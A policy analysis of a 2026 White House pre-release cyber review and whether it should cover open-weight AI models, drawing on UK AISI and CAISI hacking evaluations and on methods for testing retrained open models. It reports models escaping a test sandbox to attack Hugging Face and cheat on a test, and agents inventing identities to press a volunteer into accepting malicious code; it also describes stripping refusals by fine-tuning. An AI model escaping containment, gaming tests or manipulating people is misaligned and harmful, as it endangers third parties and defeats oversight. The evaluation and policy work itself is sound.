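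OpenAI's scale places "Critical" above "High". A model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical includes models that can, without human help, use flaws unknown to the defenders to build working exploits of every severity for many well-defended, real systems.

To check whether Sol had reached Critical, OpenAI ran it for days at a time against widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found believable leads and in some cases gained partial control over a program's memory, but it did not produce a complete working attack. Its main weakness was judgement, such as deciding which crashes deserved more effort. Anthropic similarly places Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers. The White House's reported trigger is therefore at a level that both developers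 consider serious but well short of the worst case.

OpenAI also commissioned outside tests, one of which suggests that GPT-5.6 was a smaller advance. Irregular, an AI security company, gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. Irregular judged it equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. Since GPT-5.5 was already on general release, a government relying on these results might not have asked for any delay. The ExploitBench results suggest a larger improvement. The two sets of results could both be right if Sol improved a lot at building exploits for known flaws but only a little at finding and exploiting unknown ones.

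UK AISI tested the last part of a break-in, moving through a network. Its main cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take over the whole system. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos 5 later finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5.

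The range is easier to attack than a real company network because nobody is defending it, models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the builders made sure there was a route to the end. UK AISI therefore concluded only that these models can attack small, weakly defended networks once they are inside. It also built a version called Doing Life, with antivirus software on every machine and older, insecure protocols switched off. Neither GPT-5.6 nor Mythos 5 solved it, but GPT-5.6 reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts, which suggests that basic precautions slow such a model down more than they stop it.

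"GPT-5.6 level" would roughly mean that a model can often turn a known browser flaw into a working exploit and can usually take over a small, poorly defended network from the inside, but does not reliably break into well-defended systems by itself.

### How far behind the open models were

In July UK AISI published its first public estimate of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute ran open and closed models on the same tasks, found the closed model that performed most like each open one, and counted the months between their releases. It chose two models that had been candidates for the strongest open model at hacking when they came out: GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June 2026, and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, also Chinese.

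The first set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, each covering a particular skill such as finding flaws in websites or working out what a program does without its source code. Each model had five attempts at every task. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest needed an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were about four months older. Only eight of the tasks were at expert level, so the comparison is weakest at the level that matters most. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Based on the same chart, the newsletter Import AI (2026) places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, a model from August 2025, which would make its lag longer than five months.

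On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble keeping a long plan going. If the problem was planning, better software around the model might fix it without any change to the weights. V4-Pro did considerably worse, falling below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

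UK AISI's headline figure is that recent open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. On these results, that is the lag of GLM-5.2, since V4-Pro trailed by more than that on the range. It is the right figure to use for a trigger because the best open model will reach the mark first.

Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months, according to UK AISI's internal tests. The gap seems to have narrowed since then, but two estimates from a handful of models are weak evidence of a trend. UK AISI also warned against assuming that the next catch-up would be as quick. GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from February or earlier, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps the institute had ever measured, and nobody had yet seen an open model catch up after a jump of that size.

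However, UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them. An attacker who spends weeks adapting a downloaded model to one kind of target might get more from it than the institute did in a standard test.

The open models were also much cheaper. The prices below are what the developers advertised at the time. UK AISI notes that real costs may differ because it ran the open models through other companies.

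| Model | One long run on the cyber range | Cost per narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The costs per task come from tasks that both models in a pair (Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro) solved every time. On those tasks, V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar ability. An attacker could run V4-Pro on the range about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The extra runs would help a great deal with steps that V4-Pro manages occasionally, though not with steps it can never manage. A lag measured in months doesn't reflect this advantage, and neither would a government threshold based on average success at a fixed number of tokens (the chunks of text in which developers measure and bill a model's work).

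Refusals hardly affected the results. V4-Pro sometimes refused a narrow task, mostly when it involved reverse-engineering a program, but UK AISI overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched the next candidate, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. On 23 July the British and American institutes released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gave the public a first assessment of the model's hacking ability a few days before the weights were due.

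On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The leading US models averaged 76.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the institutes did not name the American models. The 76.2% average is close to the scores OpenAI and Anthropic report for GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, so the group plausibly included both.

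The difference was larger than it looks from the percentages. The leading US models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it on none, and its whole score came from partial progress. "GPT-5.6 level" would therefore be hard to express as one average. Kimi K3's 32.2% was almost the same as the 33.2% OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Luna, though the two tests may have used different settings.

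Kimi K3 came closer on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its 10 attempts. Three and a half months earlier, no model was known to have completed all 32.

| Model | ExploitBench | Full solves of The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 78% | 6 of 10 | – |
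| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | 7 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview | 69% or 74.2% | 3 of 10 (in April) | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% or 47.9% | 2 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | – | 11 |

How far Kimi K3 lagged behind depends on the measure. Its average on the range was about the same as the 16 steps completed by Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so by that measure it was about five months behind. Measured by whether a model can finish the range at all, it was a little over three months behind Mythos Preview in April. Its lag on full browser exploits can't be calculated because it produced none.

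The single full solve should be read with caution, because one success in 10 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. But even a 10% rate could be useful to an attacker, who needs only one success. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real company, the failed attempts would probably alert somebody, which the cyber range doesn't account for.

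UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. CAISI also places models on a general scale of cyber ability, on which an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model with a 50% chance would rise to about 91%. CAISI normally bases this estimate on many kinds of task. For Kimi K3 it had only ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in one piece of software, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. It would also understate the ability of a model that was weak on browser engines but good at attacking websites.

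Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. The institutes had switched off the external safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so those models' scores are much higher than what the public could get from them. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with Fable 5's filters on, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, which scores 40% with its own safeguards off. For an attacker without special access, the gap would therefore be much smaller than 32% against 76%.

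This is perhaps the best argument for setting the trigger lower for open models than for closed ones. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A trigger at GPT-5.6 level would cover an open model only when that time had run out. But a much lower trigger would cover models like Kimi K3 that still fail at the most dangerous step, and would burden their publishers for little gain in security.

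### A fixed trigger or a moving one

Officials could be using "GPT-5.6 level" to mean a fixed trigger, set at what GPT-5.6 could do in the summer of 2026. They could also mean the state of the art, in which case the trigger would rise whenever a better closed model appears.

If the trigger stays fixed at GPT-5.6 level, the lag gives a rough date for when an open-weight model would reach it. OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. Adding 4 to 7 months puts an open-weight match between late October 2026 and late January 2027. Counting from the public launch on 9 July moves both dates about two weeks later. The older lag of 6 to 10 months, counted from the preview, would put the match between late December 2026 and late April 2027.

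The same calculation for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, gives a window of early August to early November 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in late September that Zhipu's next open model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. That timing fits the window and provides a small check on the method, though the researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

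This calculation still relies on a lag measured before the April jump and assumes that open developers would keep the same pace. A later estimate puts the gap at the upper end of UK AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. With that lag, an open model would match GPT-5.6 between late December and late January. The two estimates used different tests, so the difference between them does not show that open models had fallen further behind.

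If the trigger instead moves with the best closed model, an open model that lags by even one month would stay exempt for as long as closed models keep improving. An open model that matched GPT-5.6 in January 2027 would be compared with the closed models available then. The checks would cover an open model only if it overtook the best closed model or caught up during a long pause in closed development. The White House could therefore announce that open models were included and never have to review one.

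The closed models did keep improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range that the institute built with stronger security and no planted route to the end. OpenAI's two newer models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. An open model that matched GPT-5.6 at that point would have met a fixed trigger but clearly fallen short of one that moved with the best closed models.

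"Mythos-class" is ambiguous in the same way, because it covers a line of models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. If someone takes the class to mean the newest Mythos model, their trigger changes with each new release, even if they didn't intend it to.

A middle option is to tie the trigger to what the best closed model could do a set number of months earlier. If officials set that at six months, the rule would always cover the best open models if they trailed closed ones by four months, and never if they trailed by seven. UK AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, so whether the best open models were covered would depend on which tests officials used.

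Whether the trigger should stay fixed or rise with each closed release depends on what the review is for. A GPT-5.6-level model is just as dangerous to an unpatched hospital network when a better model exists, which favours a fixed trigger. But if defenders have spent half a year using equally strong closed models to find and patch flaws, a newly released open model has fewer easy targets, and officials might reasonably save their limited testing time for abilities nobody has seen before. A fixed trigger would also cover more and more models over time, eventually including ones that looked quite ordinary. It would need raising at some point, but officials could decide when to do so based on how well defenders had done, rather than raising it automatically with the next closed release.

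The public evidence does not show which one the White House means. In June officials compared GPT-5.6 with Mythos, which was already more than two months old, and that comparison looks more like a fixed standard. But Axios found that the framework finished in August did not clearly define what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk.

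## August 2026: from exemption to planned inclusion

### The July fight over Chinese open models

Officials finished the framework during an argument over whether American companies should use Chinese open-weight models at all. Parts of the administration had wanted to restrict the models since 2025, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four attempts from that year. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and separately circulated draft rules under its supply-chain powers. The NSA and ONCD considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using Chinese models. The White House considered an executive order that would have let companies host those models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried that regulation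 would stifle innovation blocked all four.

By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. The model came close to the best American ones in general ability and cost much less, which alarmed American developers and officials and revived talk of a ban. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI showed that its hacking ability was much less impressive, so it would not have come near a GPT-5.6-level trigger.

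David Sacks, who still advised the White House from outside, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed developers wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months those developers or their allies proposed a way to ban open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also notes that closed developers would benefit commercially from closer scrutiny of open models.

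That week, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He also wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that engaged in theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) points out that distinguishing legitimate distillation from theft would allow the government to punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

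How much distillation contributed to Kimi K3 is uncertain. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites two sceptics, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had since joined OpenAI. Ball did not think distillation could explain away the model's performance. His view is more credible because OpenAI stood to gain if people believed the opposite.

On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which now has more than 250 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace. They opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed providers would become single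 points of failure. They also asked the government to help startups get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

Most of the big signatories had money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services, and The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that many of the letter's backers wanted to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's signature, added somewhat later, is a little odd because the New York Times reported that the company had joined Anthropic in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI may have seen no conflict between defending open weights in general and wanting action against particular Chinese companies.

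Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls it the most prominent holdout. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the criticism in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, wherever they come from, but that stopping American businesses from using them would not reduce that risk, because the people who would misuse a model for a cyberattack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He supported mandatory safety testing for all capable models, open or closed, according to Quartz (2026). His argument against a ban is good, and it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest. His testing proposal would bind Anthropic as well as its open rivals, but Anthropic already had a testing agreement and staff to deal with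 officials, so it would find the requirement easier to meet than most.

Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating what to do. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises the New York Times' reporting, the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly led the opposition. His company also founded an alliance for open security tools, which grew to over 230 members. After the outcry, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. People in the industry expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September, so the administration may only have postponed them.

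### What officials told companies on 4 August

On Monday 3 August the White House said the framework was finished. It had met the order's 1 August deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), but officials would not disclose its contents. The next day, White House staff went through it with representatives of the leading AI companies, and by that evening people who had been briefed were describing it to reporters.

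According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the most detailed account, a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose a national security risk. The June order's only condition was hacking ability above a classified threshold. The framework therefore narrows the order on grounds unrelated to how dangerous a model is, since two models with identical abilities would be treated differently if only one had published weights.

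The framework also includes a clause that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. This would reassure a bank or hospital that already runs one. The clause doesn't cover the period before release, so officials could later add a check at that stage without contradicting it.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that three people familiar with the policy had confirmed the exemption to Politico. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, described it more narrowly as an exemption for open models made by American companies. The difference matters little while the review is voluntary, because a Chinese developer would be very unlikely to volunteer. It would matter if anyone wanted to make the review compulsory,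 because only the Journal's version leaves room for treating foreign open models more strictly.

Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Elon Musk's SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. The sources also warned that the companies and the White House could disagree about what counts as state of the art. The Journal wrote that developers of state-of-the-art models "would have to voluntarily submit" them. Industry executives told the paper that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem came to light afterwards.

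According to the other leaked details, only a limited group of employees would have access to the models during the review. The models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. Officials encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the public release.

That last request makes sense for a test of hacking ability, because an early version may lack skills that the developer adds late in training. It also means the government learns about a model after the developer has spent its money and is eager to launch. The storage rules mainly protect the developer from theft. For an open model, they would be needed only until publication, although an earlier leak would still deprive defenders of any head start.

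Nothing reported about the framework, including its definition, settles whether a model counts as closed before its weights are released. Moonshot's launch plan for Kimi K3 left 11 days in which customers could use the model but not download it. If an American company did the same with a GPT-5.6-level model, it could argue that the model was exempt from the start because it planned to release the weights, and officials could reply that the model was closed on launch day.

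### From "under consideration" to a plan

The exemption looked less firm within a day. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), published on 5 August in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that officials had told the companies at Tuesday's meeting that they were considering including open-weight models. Sources familiar with the meeting said that the framework left these models out for now but might cover them later. Two of Mitchell's sources said that some in the industry felt they had received little guidance about how the framework would work. Others said this was because the framework is meant to change as the technology develops.

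Officials seem to have announced the exemption and raised the possibility of ending it at the same meeting. Most coverage that week reported only the exemption.

A week later, on 12 August, WIRED reported that the White House expected to extend the framework. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* says the framework could cover open models once they reached "frontier-level capabilities". It says this would "reverse, or at least soften" what officials had told companies earlier in the month.

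"Soften" seems closer to the truth. The framework described to companies on 4 August covered only closed models that were state of the art, and no open model was at that level in hacking. Removing the word "closed" from the definition would therefore not have brought in any open models that August. But after 12 August, a company planning to train a very strong open model had to allow for a review that, on 4 August, it could reasonably assume it would never face.

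News reports gave GPT-5.6 and the Mythos models as examples of "frontier" models, but the White House had not published a threshold. It also did not explain what officials would do if an open model proved very good at hacking. Officials had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first and widen access later. They could ask the developer of an open model to delay publishing the weights, but publication would give everyone access at once.

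Officials also gave no public reason for the change. One possible reason is a break-in at Hugging Face, the platform where many developers share open models. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards on some of its models to test how well they could hack. The models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July in an analysis published on the day of the White House meeting, Mitchell reports. The timing fits, but a simpler explanation is that officials had always meant to start with closed models because those were the ones ready to test.

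### Competition with China

Tech Brew thought the most likely reason for the exemption was to encourage American companies to build more open models and compete with the Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, gave this reading some support on 4 August, the day his colleagues briefed the companies. Speaking alongside the head of Reflection AI at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, he said the administration wanted to make American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The administration's AI Action Plan had already described leading American open models as strategically valuable because the rest of the world might adopt them as a standard.

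The Brookings Institution commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues more broadly that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed models in the US and leave other countries to lead in open ones. Whether a short voluntary review counts as a penalty is debatable, but even a month's delay puts a developer at a disadvantage when a rival can publish in the meantime.

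Critics thought the exemption would help Chinese AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings noted the "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. He thought the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

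Chan's description seems right, but it is hard to see how the exemption itself provides the boost. Moonshot would not have submitted Kimi K3 to a voluntary American review under any definition. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy made this point to Axios, saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models and that limits on their use were a separate fight over access and procurement. Chinese developers do gain from the review of closed models, because OpenAI may have to wait up to a month and they do not. That gain is noticeable compared with the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI measured in hacking ability. But making American open models wait as well would increase it.

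On competition alone, then, the exemption was a reasonable choice, but Axios had reported in July that powerful American alternatives to the Chinese models were "still limited at best". With so few available in August, the exemption could help only by encouraging companies to build better ones, which officials said a week later they expected to review.

### Small developers and defenders

Cairncross also called open source "vital" because startups and independent developers might lack access to the most advanced systems without it. A review would be harder on a small developer than on OpenAI. The developer has to negotiate the terms, prepare a version for testing and answer the testers' questions, and a startup may be counting on the launch for its first revenue.

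The framework covers only state-of-the-art models, which already protects most small developers. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it, and Ramkumar's sources thought even SpaceX and Meta might. A company that can afford to train a model at GPT-5.6 level can probably afford to hire a few people to deal with the government. The harder case would be a small team that trains somebody else's open model further for security work, because it might cross the threshold for very little money and would have no experience of dealing with the NSA.

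In Las Vegas, Cairncross argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" its adoption. He preferred a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which government and companies exchange information and respond quickly. This is a fair complaint about detailed rules written into law, but it doesn't explain the exemption, because the voluntary review is the flexible structure he was defending. CyberScoop (2026) reports that he told the same audience the administration had tried to keep the order from being regulatory. If the review is light enough for OpenAI, concern about regulatory burden doesn't justify exempting an equally capable open model.

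A better argument is that the review was designed for a different kind of product. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) contends that closed and open models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would produce paperwork without equal protection. Much of that is true, since limited early access and supervised use by trusted partners suit a model that stays on its developer's machines. These differences are a reason not to use the same procedure for both, but open models could still have their own. The differences matter less for the test itself, since the same tasks will show whether either kind of model can build a working exploit.

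The Hugging Face break-in is a good example of the letter's claim about defenders. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards hindered the work. It had to send the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers could not tell whether the customer was responding to an attack or planning one. Hugging Face therefore ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline and identified the passwords and keys that the attackers had touched, according to Uren. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have needed, and it kept the company's sensitive data in-house.

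This is strong evidence against banning open models, which is how Uren uses it. It is much weaker evidence against testing them, since a review before release would have delayed GLM-5.2 by a few weeks at most. A special closed model for vetted defenders might also have worked, though Hugging Face would have needed approval in advance and had to send its data outside the company. The companies that signed the July letter did not commit to opposing tests either. They praised openness partly because it allows "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". Their warning about premature restrictions could cover a review that delayed publication, but they did not mention one.

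### The security case for including them

The main argument for testing open models was that nobody can recall the weights after release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes safety tests for all AI models before and after release, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Access to the American market could depend on passing. This goes well beyond the White House plan, which covers only hacking and has no pass mark. It would also give Chinese developers with American customers a reason to submit their models, which the voluntary framework does not. But it shares a weakness Amodei identified in a ban, since limiting market access does not deter a criminal who has downloaded the model.

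PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* argues that the summer's accidents undercut the case for the exemption, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into real computer systems during safety tests. On 4 August, UK AISI disclosed that agents built on the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, Nextgov reports.

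However, all of these models were closed, and their developers were already the main targets of the framework. The incidents also happened during testing, so a review shortly before release could have come too late to prevent some of them. The incidents do show how much damage a model at this level might do without its safeguards. Uren expected open models to be capable of the same sort of hacking before long, with safeguards that users could easily remove. OpenAI had switched its safeguards off on purpose, so the Hugging Face break-in was a preview of what an altered open model could do.

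Uren's timing is more debatable. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, and Kimi K3 was still well short of Sol on browser exploits that July. Leaving open models out for a few months was therefore a small risk, but a permanent exemption would have been a much larger one. It would also have let developers avoid the review by publishing a model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic would be unlikely to do that, since their businesses depend on keeping weights closed. Google, however, also publishes open models, the Gemma series, and under the August definition only its closed models could be covered.

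Companies that use open models had a more ordinary reason to want them included. A bank choosing between a closed model and an open one could ask whether each had been eligible for the review, whether the developer had submitted it, and what the developer changed afterwards. PYMNTS expects AI buyers to ask such questions routinely. The bank would still not know from the answers whether its own copy was safe to connect to a system that moves customers' money.

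## How a check before release could work for an open-weight model

No official has described how a review of an open-weight model would work. The order gives the steps for any covered model, and the August reports add some detail for closed ones. Anything beyond that is inference from those two sources and from what developers of open models have done voluntarily.

### Asking whether a model is covered

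The order lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that the order sets no deadline for the answer. The firm also expects developers to have little ability to challenge a decision, because the benchmark used to make it is classified.

If a check wrongly clears an open model, the release can't be undone. That is a reason to check early, but an early result may not hold for the finished model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the model's training data, post-training, tools or release method. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

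Under that approach, an NSA decision about a partly trained model would lapse if the developer kept training it. If a company put a model through the review as a closed product and decided months later to publish the weights, it would have to submit the model again. Neither the order nor the August reports mention this case.

### Handing over the file

The order refers only to "access" to a model. For a closed model, this can mean a connection to the developer's machines, with the safeguards reduced. Testers need to be able to retrain an open model, because anyone will be able to do so once it is released.

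Government testers could train a model without holding a copy of its weights, by using a service similar to Tinker. Tinker is run by Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models founded by Mira Murati, and lets customers train a model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's computers. But the NSA would then be sending classified test material to a private company's machines, so it would probably insist on having a copy of the weights for at least part of the work.

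The largest open models are about three terabytes and would take less than seven hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Getting a model to run properly on isolated government computers could take much longer, and a badly configured model scores lower on tests than it should.

Confirming that the released model is the one officials tested would be easier for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Testers could record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. If the government published the code, anyone could check the download against it on release day. This would cost almost nothing, but no reported rule provides for it.

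### Testing what other people could make of it

Testing the model only as shipped would miss capabilities that users can add by retraining it. The tester therefore has to do some of that retraining to estimate what a skilled user could make the model do.

OpenAI ran a check like this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model heavily but could not build one like it from scratch, since an attacker who could do that would not need the release. They then played the attacker. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero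 while largely preserving its general ability. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, then tested it on harder, professional puzzles and on five small cyber ranges.

The extra training raised scores on the professional puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. They stayed below those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already rated below its High level for hacking. On the ranges, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The researchers also tried other ways to raise the model's scores, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High, and OpenAI went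 ahead with the release.

This study tested cyber skills directly, so there is no need to extrapolate from another field. But its reassuring result may not hold for a model from late 2026. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too soon. A newer model that can already follow a long plan might gain much more from hacking practice. The researchers also said they might have underestimated what the model could do, because the training puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software and the software they used around the model was fairly simple. A government tester could use the same method but would have to repeat the test on each new model.

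Thinking Machines ran a similar test in 2026 on its own open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that copies it trained to comply with harmful requests were no more useful for hacking or for chemical and biological weapons than existing open models. The company also gave four outside organisations early access, and one of them, FAR.AI, tested for cyber and weapons risks. As described, the retraining only removed refusals and was not meant to make the models better at hacking, so the test was less demanding than OpenAI's.

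The tester has to decide how strong an attacker to assume. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. Most people are in the first group, but once a professional team has stripped the safeguards and uploaded the result, ordinary users can download it. It therefore makes more sense to assume the best-equipped attacker who is likely to try than the average user. The tester must still choose a budget, because with enough money almost any model can be made better at hacking.

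The tester also has to decide what to compare the result with. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both gave a lot of weight to whether their models would add anything to what people could already download. That is sensible for a single release, since holding back a model no better than those already available protects nobody. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any of them seeming like a big step. A fixed trigger at GPT-5.6 level would guard against this, unlike a rule based only on the difference from existing open models.

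### Safeguards that survive retraining

A reviewer could worry much less about altered copies if developers could build safeguards that survived retraining, but most existing safeguards don't. *Unlearning*, for example, is further training meant to erase a particular kind of knowledge from a finished model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best unlearning methods hold up for only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Anyone who can run a large model could do that much retraining with little effort.

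A more promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training text of some models and left them in for another. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did just as well on everything else. They also resisted retraining on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, a result more than ten times better than that of the safeguards the team added to finished models for comparison.

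The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining the model with giving it documents containing that information.

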